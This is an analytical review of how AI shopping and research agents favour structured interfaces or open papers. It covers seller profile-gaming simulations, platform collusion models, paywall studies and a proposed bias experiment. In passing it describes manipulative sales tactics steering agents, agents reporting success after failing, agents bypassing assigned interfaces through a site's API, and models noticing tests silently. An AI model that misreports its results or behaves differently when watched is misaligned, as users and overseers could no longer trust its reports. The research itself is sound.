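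A gap in Shopify's tools may be part of the cause. Before the test, a developer whose team ran agents on eight Shopify stores complained on the company's forum in a post titled *No UCP successor for search_shop_policies_and_faqs before the Aug 31 sunset*. Shopify was about to retire an MCP server that agents used to look up shipping, returns and warranty terms. The replacement covered the catalogue and the cart, but the developer couldn't find a tool in it for looking up those terms.

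Shopify's developer guide *Migrate from Storefront MCP* now lists a replacement tool called "ask_business". The tools that Shopify stores offer to agents working in a browser also include a policy search, though only some browsers support these tools so far. An agent might therefore find a store's returns policy through one structured interface but not another.

Checkouts inside chatbots have similar gaps. Forrester notes that many lack stock levels, delivery promises and loyalty benefits. A returning customer with a 10% loyalty discount could pay more through the chatbot than on the shop's website, even though the chatbot's checkout is easier for the agent to use.

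When a structured interface lacks important information, the agent should usually check the shop's ordinary pages. This extra step is likely to be a small inconvenience compared with a present that arrives late or a booking the user can't cancel.

### Letting agents in or keeping them out

In November 2026, OpenAI returned to purchases by agents with a system that relied less on special checkouts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment method for agents that businesses can accept with their existing systems. The user approves each purchase, and the card network then issues a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one. The service launched first for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

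If ChatGPT Wallet works well on ordinary websites, agents will have less reason to prefer shops with a dedicated checkout. But websites may still block agents by accident, and fraud systems may reject legitimate purchases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI has published advice for businesses on letting its agents through firewalls, uploading product feeds and setting up profiles in ChatGPT.

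Some companies keep agents out on purpose. Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site. If United does this, an agent that tries to book a United flight itself will almost certainly fail, so choosing another airline might seem right.

But the user can still book the United flight. The agent could recommend it, explain that United doesn't allow agents to book, and provide a link. Booking it would take the user a few minutes, which is worthwhile if the flight is three hours shorter. An agent that books the longer flight without mentioning this option is treating a flight it can't book as one the user can't book either.

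*Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a 15-fold rise in AI shopping orders on Shopify. This rise was measured in a real market, but it doesn't show that shops with structured interfaces took sales from shops without them. Profound's figures, also from a real product, show where ChatGPT gets its offers and how it ranks them, but not whether users buy worse products as a result.

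Sellers can gain by rewriting product titles and tool descriptions, but the experiments that showed this mostly changed one seller's text and left the other sellers' text unchanged. Predictions of what happens when many sellers adapt come from simulations.

### Websites that rewrite their profiles

*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation of this kind called WildRegistry. An agent answers requests by choosing which of 100 websites to query. Before choosing, it sees only a short profile written by each site, and none of the site's documents. The simulation replays 9,771 real search requests in their original order.

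Ten of the sites could rewrite their profiles after each day's requests, while the other 90 kept theirs fixed. Each of the ten had information only on which requests it had received and whether the agent had cited its documents. It could leave its profile alone, add claims its record supported, or add claims its record didn't support. In the main experiment the sites' documents never changed, so a new profile could make a site look more useful but couldn't improve what it offered.

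A site tries to gain exposure, which depends on how often the agent cites its documents and how prominently. The user cares about relevance. If a share α of an answer's weight moves from a source with relevance r₁ to one with relevance r₂, the user's result changes by

α · (r₂ − r₁)

Suppose relevance is rated from 0 to 3, and a fifth of the answer's weight moves from a source rated 3 to one rated 1. The new source gains 0.2 in exposure, while the weighted relevance of the user's answer falls by 0.4. The site's owner has no reason to reverse the change, because the owner's goal doesn't include the user's loss.

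Over 60 days, rewriting raised the ten sites' exposure by 48.6%, and the agent chose slightly worse sites. The quality scores in this table are higher when the agent ranks more relevant sites or documents near the top of its first five, with a maximum of 100:

| Version | Quality of chosen sites | Quality of final documents | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 |
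| Rewritten profiles | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 |
| Rewritten profiles, with delivery records | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 |

The harm to users was small, at 1.25 points for the choice of sites and 0.47 for the final documents. It also varied between runs, with site quality falling by 0.40 and 1.15 points in two repeats of the rewriting condition.

The sites needed feedback to succeed. In a separate 30-day comparison, exposure was 4.17 for fixed profiles, 4.23 for profiles stuffed with keywords, and 5.19 for profiles rewritten from each site's own records. Real businesses are starting to get feedback too. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* (November 2026) announces a service that lets them manage their information and see how people engage with them in ChatGPT.

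The last row of the table shows a remedy that Guo and colleagues call Delivery-Evidence Credit. If a site has helped with a similar request before, the system adds evidence of this to the site's profile. It also withholds a request from a site that has rewritten its profile and has been chosen at least twice for similar requests without ever earning a citation.

In one case, the agent chose Academia.edu for a question about the history of golf tourism in Spain after the site had added a claim about research and sustainability to its profile. The site had repeatedly failed to supply useful documents for similar questions. The system replaced it with the *Guardian*, which had a relevant article in its record, and the quality score for that request rose from 75.73 to 81.91.

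The remedy raised quality above its level with fixed profiles, while the ten sites kept about 90% of their extra exposure. Correcting misleading profiles may not account for all of the improvement. The agent choosing from fixed profiles had no delivery records, which might have helped it even if no site had rewritten anything.

A site the agent never chooses can't build a record, so a system like this could entrench already popular sites. In WildRegistry, the remedy didn't make the ten most exposed sites more dominant than they were with rewriting alone. A real market would be a harder test, because new sellers keep arriving and many would have no record.

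WildRegistry doesn't measure legibility bias, since every profile is plain text and equally easy to read. Its result is more relevant to what happens once all sellers are legible. If every hotel has a profile that an agent can easily read, hotels will compete over what they claim in it, and the agent will need some way to check those claims.

### When the platform adapts too

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models a market in which the platform adapts too, and predicts much greater harm. The model has six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The products range in quality from 0.20 to 0.90, and each seller chooses how persuasively to describe its product and how much to pay for a better position. The platform chooses how much weight to give these payments in its ranking, which products to endorse, and whether to display a decoy that makes another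 product look better.

The agent is a formula instead of a language model. It gives each product a score:

U = α · quality − β · price + B

Here α and β are the weights on quality and price, and B is the sum of the agent's biases. A prominent position, an endorsement, persuasive wording or a helpful decoy raises a product's score. The agent is more likely to choose products with higher scores. Affonso based the size of the biases on published experiments, including ACES.

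The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning that gradually favours whichever actions have earned the most. They don't communicate. Affonso ran the market for 20,000 rounds in each of 100 trials and measured consumer surplus, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
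| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers adapted, consumers did better. Sellers of good products earned more per sale, so they invested more in persuasive descriptions, which steered the agent towards quality. This result depends on the assumption that better products are more profitable. When the platform also adapted, it learned to rank by payment, so sellers of poor products could buy prominent positions. The combined harm was 37.1%, more than double the 17.4% sum of the two separate effects.

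In another test, Affonso fixed the weight on payments and let the sellers adapt. Their persuasion helped consumers when payments made up as much as two-thirds of the ranking, but reduced consumer surplus by 69% when the ranking depended entirely on payments. OpenAI's stated policy is far from this extreme. The company describes its product results as separate from ads, and Constantin reports that it isn't taking a cut of purchases for now.

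The 37.1% loss is a prediction about a simplified market, and nobody has measured such a loss in a real one. The model also leaves out differences between interfaces, because the agent sees every product in the same display. A preference for product feeds could be added to B as another bonus, but its effect would depend on which sellers could get a feed and what it cost them.

The agent's biases also stay fixed for all 20,000 rounds, whereas a real company could retrain an agent that kept choosing poor products. This matters most for position bias, which alone produces a 29.4% loss in the model, while persuasive wording alone leaves consumers 10.3% better off. Wadi and Ma found that position affected agents' final choices mainly when they used little reasoning, so agents that reason for longer might avoid much of the predicted harm.

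## Research agents and the literature they cannot open

When an agent reviews scientific papers, some of the best evidence may be in papers it can't open. A paywall rules out a paper before the agent can weigh it against others, whereas an agent that distrusts a shop can still compare the shop's products with others.

An agent that has no chance of reading a paper has no reason to spend effort on it, so skipping it isn't in itself legibility bias. But the answer may suffer in much the same way, and a user who sees only the cited papers may not notice that others are missing.

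### Where a paper drops out

In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe how their system, Deep Research, searches and filters the literature. A language model turns the user's question into queries for seven sources, including PubMed and Google Scholar, which typically return several hundred candidates. One model ranks these by how closely their abstracts match the question in meaning. Another scores the top-ranked candidates and keeps 15 to 25.

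In its fast mode, the system answers from titles, abstracts and citation records. In its deep mode, it downloads the full papers, picks out the most relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. Abstracts are usually free, so the system can shortlist a paywalled paper and then have to drop it because it can't download the full text.

Other papers never reach the agent because the index it searches doesn't list them. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that OpenAlex, a free index of research, included 70% of the biology journals in the Chinese database Wanfang but only 19% of its philosophy and religion journals.

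In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found several more obstacles when they asked AI tools to search for 102 known articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The subscription database Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar searches full text and returned 183, but it interrupted both coding agents in the study. The publisher Wiley provides older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a text search can't find the phrase in them.

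Websites can block agents from articles that are free to read. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles. The site did not block Codex, which found eight.

An agent without a subscription can still read a paywalled paper if the author has put a copy in a public repository and the agent looks for it.

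### The same agents with a library login

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5) twice with the same prompt, once without a library login and once with the University of Manchester's subscriptions:

| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
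| The 62 on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published from 2020 | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

This is strong evidence that access mattered, because the models and the task stayed the same. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the subscriptions, since logging in also let the agents into some sites that had blocked them. The test also covered only one topic, with one run in each condition.

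Some of the missing articles were important. Without controlled access to subscriptions, five tools each found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in depth. Together they named three of the four articles specifically about it, but missed one published in *Weather* in 1998.

But a low success rate doesn't prove that paywalls are to blame. Weidener and colleagues cite a comparison in which the AI research assistant Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies and traditional searches found 94.5%, and they attribute the gap to Elicit's reliance on open literature. The comparison comes from Lau and Golder (2025), *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, who tested Elicit on four published reviews. Their data don't support this explanation, because Elicit selected candidates by title and abstract, which doesn't require the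 full text.

Across the four reviews, Elicit missed 125 of 206 eligible studies:

| What happened to the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Elicit found it but screened it out | 34 |
| In Elicit's index and open, but not found | 51 |
| In the index and closed, and not found | 25 |
| Not in the index | 15 |

Closed access and gaps in the index could therefore explain at most 40 of the 125 misses. If Elicit had included all 40, it would still have found only 59% of the eligible studies. It also found 11 eligible studies that the traditional searches had missed, several of which were not in the main medical databases.

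Deep-research agents, which run many searches before writing a report, also miss many relevant papers, for reasons that are hard to separate. In *TaxoBench* (2026), three recent agents found at most 25% of the papers that experts had cited. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), the best of seven agents missed about half of the papers behind an expert dataset on a heart protein. Of the real papers the agents cited, 37% were closed-access, so a paywall doesn't always keep a paper out of the answer. But an agent can cite a closed-access paper after reading only its abstract, and the measurement the user needs may be in a table in the full text.

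### How much is open in each field

Weidener and colleagues estimate that 46% to 50% of newly published research is open in some form. They put the share above 80% in astronomy, tropical medicine and fertility research, at about 50% to 55% in biomedicine, and below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. An agent that reads only open papers could therefore be much better informed about astronomy than about chemical engineering.

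The figures for the most and least open fields come from surveys published in 2018 and may no longer be accurate. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) supports the astronomy figure, finding that 80.5% of the papers in its newer sample were open. The chemical engineering figure needs a similar update before anyone relies on it.

A field's average also gives little information about which papers are missing. Weidener and colleagues note that many of the most influential journals rely mainly on subscriptions, and that about 80% of articles with author-paid publication fees come from authors in rich countries. An agent limited to open papers might miss important results from leading journals and find less work by researchers who can't afford the fees.

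Weidener and colleagues relied on open literature because automated access to licensed papers costs too much. This may be reasonable for a developer, but a university user whose library already pays for the papers would lose a lot by accepting it.

### Citations from memory

A model can favour open papers even when it doesn't search. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had to answer from memory. They produced 69,557 citations, and Naser matched 40,529 of them to real papers in three databases.

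Open papers made up 77.3% to 91.8% of confirmed citations, depending on the model. Naser compares this with a general baseline of 50% to 55%, which would mean the models cited open work about 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected.

The baseline isn't matched to the topics, though, and the models gave real references most often in AI, where much of the research is free online. If, for example, AI supplied 30% of the confirmed citations and 90% of its papers are open, while half the papers in the other fields are open, a model with no preference for open papers would cite them 62% of the time. The models' references were also heavily cited, with a median of at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in these fields. If heavily cited papers are more often open, the fair baseline would be higher still.

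Any remaining preference probably comes from training data. That data probably included more open papers, so models can reproduce their titles and authors more accurately. The models that invented the fewest references also cited the largest share of open papers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A library login would not help a model that answers from memory, because it never tries to open a paper. An agent that does try can still fail to read any closed papers, even if it can list every one by title. An agent that searches may miss closed papers at two stages, first because it recalls mostly open papers when it writes its queries, and then because it can't download some of the closed papers it finds.

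Naser tested small and mid-sized models, but not the largest ones or systems that search. This makes the results a poor guide to how a late-2026 research agent cites, but they show that removing paywalls might not remove the whole preference.

### When agents choose their own problems

Access can also affect which questions an agent asks. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave large groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make useful progress. Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Within a few weeks, the agents produced enough results for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science, and proposed eight programmes of experiments in catalysis.

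The agents usually began by building a collection of papers, then took their problems and methods from it. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that literature nobody in the project could reach "contributed nothing". The agents couldn't work on an open problem or apply a technique if it appeared only in a closed paper.

This also affects claims of novelty. Suppose an agent proves a bound that a subscription journal published in 1998. If the abstract doesn't mention the bound and the agent can't open the paper, the agent may present an old result as new. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that their claims of novelty have this limit. Weidener and colleagues' system has a similar weakness, because it uses abstracts and whatever full texts it has stored to assess whether an idea is new.

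Gusev and Bernal Neira included a partial remedy in one of their prompts. They told the agents to keep working when they couldn't obtain a relevant paper, but to list it as unread so that a person could supply a copy later. This takes little effort and shows the user where the gaps are, much as a shopping agent can recommend a flight that it isn't allowed to book.

Gusev and Bernal Neira didn't repeat any run with fuller access to the literature, so nobody knows which problems the agents would have chosen with it. The agents also searched more widely than the researchers could have, and a person with every journal subscription but little time might have missed more.

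### Would the closed papers change the answer?

Open papers can be as good as closed ones. If an open paper and a closed one report equally good evidence for the same finding, an agent loses little by reading only the open one.

People also cite open work more. *Open Science, Open Innovation?* (2025) found that open papers were 38% more common among research cited in patents than in OpenAlex as a whole. This is close to the lower end of Naser's range, although the fields and baselines differ.

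Free access may not be the main reason. In *Discoverability matters*, Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that patents cited a disproportionate number of free articles from established subscription journals, even though papers from fully open journals were at least as close in content to the patents that cited them. They suggest that inventors and patent examiners find the established journals more easily, so people, too, seem to favour research that is easier to find.

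Agents could still make it worse if researchers copy references from models that favour open papers, because those papers will then gain citations and become even easier to find. Naser warns that this could reduce the visibility of fields that publish mainly in subscription journals.

Closed papers don't seem harder for an agent to use when it has licensed access. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) ran the same model on open papers and on 1,004 closed papers, obtained through an institution, about diseases such as Ebola and Zika. The model performed about equally well on both, though it was slightly worse on the open papers at deciding from the full text whether a paper was relevant.

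Whether missing papers lead to a wrong conclusion depends on how their results differ from the rest. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into a weighted average. If closed studies carry a share w of the total weight, leaving them out changes the average by

w · (open average − closed average)

Suppose the open trials of a drug show an average improvement of 6 points, the closed trials show 2, and the two groups carry equal weight. The full average is 4, so an agent that reads only the open trials overstates the benefit by 2 points. If both groups show 4 points, the agent gets the right average but should be less certain of it, because it has less evidence.

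Existing reviews only hint at how often this matters. *Prevalence of Anxiety Among Medical, Dental, and Nursing Students* initially accepted only open papers, then dropped the rule after peer review and gained one study, for a total of nine. *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles* brought together comparisons from 187 meta-analyses and found that the effect of missing data on their results was unclear. It studied unpublished and hard-to-find research, not paywalls, but the same method would work for closed papers.

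To show that reading only open papers harms an agent's conclusions, an experimenter would give the same agent the same questions with either all the relevant papers or only the open ones. Each version would need several runs on many topics, and experts would compare the conclusions without knowing which papers the agent had read. A third version should leave out the same number of papers, chosen at random, because a worse conclusion from the open papers might only mean that the agent had less to read.

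Al Kalbani and colleagues have many of the materials for a small version of this test. They gave three tools all 102 articles and had two experts rate the resulting reviews without knowing which tool wrote which. They could ask Codex to write one review from the 42 articles it found without a login, another from all 102, and several more from random sets of 42. Suppose the experts found that the first review's conclusions about where the Spanish plume comes from or how it sets off storms differed from those of the full review, and the conclusions of the random-set reviews didn't. The lack of the closed articles would then be the likely reason.

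## How to test for the bias

No published experiment seems to have made agents choose between better and worse options while varying which option had the structured interface. The test proposed below would do both by combining the four simulated shops of Steiner and colleagues, the randomised choices Allouah and colleagues used in ACES, and the hidden source names Song and colleagues used in their searches.

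### The closest existing test

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces. In every task, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and was best on everything the user cared about. Each task had two versions with the same products and prices, but in one the site used eight common sales tactics to steer shoppers towards a random set of other products. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without these tactics but only 17.3% of runs with them.

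One of the tactics was friction, which meant extra steps for some actions, such as reaching a product that the site didn't favour. The researchers also tried each tactic alone with GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, running 20 tasks three times each. Some of the results were:

| Tactic | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 60 of 60 |
| Extra steps for some products and corrections | 57 of 60 |
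| Full price revealed late | 50 of 60 |
| Favoured products ranked first | 45 of 60 |
| Favoured products in sponsored slots | 38 of 60 |
| All eight tactics together | 31 of 60 |

Friction reduced purchases of the best product by only three, which could easily be chance. This model apparently took a few extra steps when they led to the best product, and a prominent rival product distracted it far more. That is some evidence against a strong legibility bias, but every product was on a web page, and the researchers didn't vary how much better the best one was. The model might have skipped the extra steps more often if they had gained the user only a dollar.

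### Four shops, one interface each

In the proposed test, two of the four shops have an MCP server and no website, and the other two have a website and no MCP server. The user wants a particular desk lamp, which only one shop of each kind stocks.

The user tells the agent that the lamp is worth $180 to them, so the value of an offer, v, is $180 minus the price, with one point per dollar. The structured shop charges $100, so v = 80. The messy shop charges $100, $90 or $80, so its offer is better by 0, 10 or 20 points.

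Using price alone avoids a problem that Li, Epperson and colleagues found with more complicated requests. When a user gave two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought the inspected product that was best on the preference listed first. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. An experimenter could add such requests later, but would then have to decide how much each feature is worth.

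The experimenter then runs each task again with the two shops' interfaces swapped. The shops keep their names, prices and places in the list. If both charge $100 and one shop's share of the agent's choices rises from 23% with a website to 77% with an MCP server, the interface must have caused the change. Across tasks, the experimenter rotates which shops stock the lamp and which interface each one has.

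When the prices differ, the swap gives the cheaper lamp to the structured shop. The agent should then choose that shop more often. If it doesn't, price probably has little effect on what it chooses, and its other choices will be hard to interpret.

The experimenter also has to block access to the shops by any route other than the interfaces being tested. In one experiment described in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, the agent ignored both interfaces in four of 21 runs and sent requests directly to the website's own API. The software behind the four simulated shops also has its own API, so an agent could do the same there.

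### Forced runs to measure p and c

The swap can reveal that the interface affects the agent's choice, but the agent may be right to expect trouble with the website. The next step is therefore to measure p and c for each interface in forced runs, where the agent has only one shop to buy from and one way to reach it. The experimenter checks the shop's order record to see whether the agent bought the right lamp, since an agent can report success when it has failed.

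Each model needs its own forced runs. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, making a shop easier to read raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 32% to 86%, but Grok 4 Fast's only from 64% to 94%. The gap between interfaces may be much smaller for newer models. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared screens with APIs on tasks from four competitions, using the same model and the same software operations for both. The scores were within four points of each other, and the screen did better in two of the four competitions. An experimenter who used success rates from 2025 could therefore excuse a preference that a newer model's success rates no longer justify.

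Telling an agent which interface to use doesn't ensure that it will use it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* found that such an instruction made little difference, while removing the login details for the other route worked much better. All 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls then used only the command line. However, two of 17 MCP runs never called an MCP tool, so the experimenter still has to check what the agent did.

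The same paper warns that faults in the set-up can distort the results. An error in one configuration file caused the server to reject every MCP call, but the run looked like an ordinary partial failure. Only the agent's closing message revealed the cause. Before the researchers fixed the error, failed runs appeared to account for more than 40% of MCP spending. The corrected figure was 12.9%.

The cost, c, depends on how much the user minds waiting, so the request should include a price per minute of waiting. In the four shops, agents took an average of 291 seconds per task through web pages and 62 seconds through MCP. At $2 a minute, the waiting time and the model's fees together come to about $10 per task through web pages and $2 through MCP. $2 a minute is a high price, and a more patient user would have less reason to avoid the website.

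### The same information in both shops

A shop's website may lack facts that its MCP server provides, or the other way round. An agent that avoids a lamp with no listed price may be reacting to the missing price rather than the interface.

A test for the bias should separate the effect of layout from the effect of missing facts, which can matter much more. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one respect and recorded which review each model cited first. Mentioning a price raised a review's odds of being cited first at least sixfold in every model, while dividing dense text into clear sections had no consistent effect. The reviews were all plain text, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for APIs.

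One set of runs should provide the same facts through both channels. The experimenter can generate the web page and the MCP response from a single product record and use the same search engine for both, which the original four-shop experiment did not do. If the preference disappears, the agent was probably reacting to missing information or worse search results. If it remains, the format or the difficulty of using the website is the more likely cause.

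Shi, Pang and Li (2026) used this kind of matching in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* to compare MCP with typed commands. They generated both interfaces from one list of permitted actions and ran those actions through the same software. Scores still differed by format, but neither format was always better. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands in a simulated household, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands in a simulated shop. Matching the information therefore doesn't make p equal, so runs with matched information still need their own forced versions.

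Sales language should also be the same in both shops, or absent. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that format can change how persuasive such language is. They tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each choice instead of writing text. A sentence calling a product a best-seller offset a 2.0% higher price when Jev was given ordinary product descriptions, and a 10.8% higher price when it was given the same products as structured data.

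### What the agent considered, chose and bought

The experimenter should record separately which lamps the agent saw in search results, which it opened, which it first tried to buy and which it finally bought. Final orders alone don't show whether the agent preferred the lamp it bought or switched to it after a checkout for another lamp failed.

Li, Epperson and colleagues show why tests should record both visits and purchases. When they moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot, the agent visited it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. The agent had usually found the product before the move, so the change mostly affected what it did after seeing it. In a larger shop with 88 pages of results, the problem came earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol never bought the best product in 50 steered runs, and it stopped on the first page every time.

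A record of opened pages is also incomplete, because search results often reveal useful facts before the agent opens anything, as *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) points out. That paper found that opening more contrary evidence didn't necessarily lead to more accurate answers, so an agent could visit the messy shop every time and still make the wrong choice.

An agent can be right not to visit the messy lamp's website. Suppose the structured lamp has a score of 70 and c for the messy lamp is 10, made up of 4 for looking and 6 for buying. If p is 0.85 and the messy lamp is equally likely to be better by 0, 10 or 20 points, it will score 62, 70.5 or 79 once the agent has looked. The average gain from looking is (0 + 0.5 + 9) / 3, or about 3.2 points, which is less than the 4 points that looking takes off the score.

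The test therefore needs a second version in which the request gives the price at each shop, so that the agent knows the price difference before it starts. This version measures how the agent chooses between known options, while the first also measures whether it checks enough shops.

### Other things to control

Position can hide an interface effect or imitate one. When Wang gave two small models identical tools, they chose the first in the list 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. Each interface should therefore come first equally often. Testers should also check the results for each order separately, because an agent that always picks the first shop will choose each interface half the time and look balanced.

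Position also tends to matter most when the options are nearly equal, according to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. It is therefore most likely to affect runs in which both lamps cost the same, which is another reason to vary the price gap.

Agents prefer some real shops to others, so the shops in the test should have invented names and web addresses, which should also rotate. The lamp can have an invented brand for the same reason.

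The main prompt should not tell the agent to prefer tools or websites. Some products give such instructions, so a separate set of runs could add one and measure its effect. The agent may not follow the instruction, as Bechard and colleagues found when they told their hybrid agent to prefer the terminal for data operations. The software that runs the agent may also contain its own instructions, so it should stay the same throughout.

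A tight limit on steps or tokens would make websites look worse than they are. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* stopped each run after 30 steps, and the HTML agent in the four shops averaged 23, so a slightly longer task could fail because of the limit alone. Li, Epperson and colleagues allowed 250 steps, and no run reached the limit.

A model may also behave differently if it realises that the shops are fake. The experimenter can easily remove obvious clues, such as a web address that points to their own computer. Li, Epperson and colleagues had two people compare each simulated site with the real one it imitated and correct any differences. The experimenter can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. But a model may realise it is being tested without writing that down, so this check can't rule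 out the problem.

### Turning choices into points

As in the tool-choice experiments, a conditional logit can estimate how each feature of an offer affects the agent's choice. Each offer has a score:

U = β_Q · quality + β_I · structured + position

Quality is the lamp's value in points. "Structured" is 1 for an MCP shop and 0 for a website, and position adds an amount that depends on the shop's place in the list. β_Q measures how strongly the agent responds to an extra point of quality, and β_I how strongly it responds to the structured interface. The ratio β_I/β_Q is the number of quality points the agent will give up to use the structured interface.

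If β_I is 1.2 and β_Q is 0.06, the ratio is 1.2 / 0.06 = 20 points. The agent will choose each shop half the time when the messy shop's lamp is $20 cheaper.

The forced runs show how much of this preference is reasonable. Suppose they give the same values as in the hotel example, with p = 0.9 and c = 2 for the structured shop and p = 0.85 and c = 10 for the messy one. With v = 80 for the structured lamp, the warranted premium is again about 14.1 points. The agent requires 20, so about 6 points are excess, and it will pass up savings of up to about $6 that the user would have wanted.

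The table shows how often this agent would choose the structured shop, alongside an agent that is equally sensitive to quality but asks for only the warranted premium:

| Messy lamp is better by | Biased agent | Unbiased agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 77% | 70% |
| 10 points | 65% | 56% |
| 20 points | 50% | 41% |
| 30 points | 35% | 28% |

Both agents mostly choose the structured shop when the gap is 0 or 10, so a majority for that shop doesn't prove bias. The row for 30 points would be a useful addition to the basic design, because if an agent still chose the structured shop more than half the time at a gap of 20, the basic test could show only that its ratio was above 20.

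Buecheler and colleagues used a similar method to measure the effect of sales language in terms of price. They gave models two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a 1.6% higher price cancelled the effect. When the sentence said that nine out of ten buyers keep the product, the model chose it only 72% of the time at equal prices, but it took a 22.3% higher price to cancel the effect. Runs with equal lamps could mislead in the same way about the strength of an interface effect.

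The ratio can also be large simply because β_Q is small. In the same study, Nova Micro kept choosing some of the promoted products at more than double the price, but it hardly responded to price in general. It chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%. The lamp test should therefore include runs in which both shops have the same interface and only the price differs. If an agent often buys the more expensive lamp in those runs, a high ratio is weak evidence that it favours one interface over the other.

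If the agent makes the same choice every time, as some models did in the tool-schema experiment by Li and colleagues, the test gives no usable ratio. Trying larger price gaps might show where such an agent switches.

The warranted premium also depends on whether the agent can try again after a failure. The calculation assumes the agent gets one attempt. If failures are obvious and the agent can then try the other shop, the messy shop is worth trying first once its lamp is 9.5 points better. An agent that chose the messy shop only when the gap reached 20 points would then have an excess of 10.5 points instead of 6. The tester should state in the request whether the agent gets a second attempt.

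### How many trials the test needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a rise in a shop's share from 50% to 60%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent trials in each arm is

n = (1.96 · √(2 · 0.55 · 0.45) + 0.84 · √(0.5 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.4))² / 0.1² ≈ 390

Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, since an agent that picks a certain shop once will probably pick it again. If each task has k runs and a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between tasks, the experimenter needs 1 + (k − 1) · ρ times as many trials as if the runs were independent. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the test needs about 1,440 trials per arm, spread over 144 tasks. Even with unlimited runs of each task, it would need at least 117 tasks, and the four-shop testbed has only 91.

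Swapping the interfaces within each task cancels many of the differences between tasks, but it doesn't help if the interface matters much more in some tasks than in others. Buecheler and colleagues had only six product pairs in each category, and the price rise that one sentence could offset ranged from 10% to more than 26% between pairs. Because of this variation, they warn that their margins of error may be too narrow. Adding new tasks is therefore usually more useful than repeating old ones.

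Measuring the excess over the warranted premium is harder than detecting an effect. Even if that premium were known exactly, it would take roughly 640 independent choices, divided equally among the three price gaps, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ratio of 20 from one of 14.1.

But the warranted premium isn't known exactly, and it is very sensitive to p. If p for the website were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the warranted premium would be 20 and the apparent bias would vanish. If p were 0.90, the premium would be 8.9 and the apparent bias would almost double. Measuring p to within two percentage points takes about 1,200 independent forced runs. An experimenter who used nearly the whole budget for choice runs could measure the ratio precisely but have little idea how much of it was justified.

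### Results that would count against the bias

An agent can also prefer the structured shop because it misjudges its own chance of success. To check for this, the tester should give the agent the measured values of p and c in one set of runs, much as Ding and colleagues gave their model the odds for each box. If the excess disappears, the agent was probably misjudging the website. That error still cost the user money, but better estimates could fix it.

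The main results would have different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Swapping the interfaces doesn't change the shops' shares | The agent has no interface preference large enough for the test to detect |
| The ratio is about equal to the warranted premium | The agent is responding sensibly to cost and unreliability |
| The ratio is clearly below the warranted premium | The agent uses messy interfaces too much |
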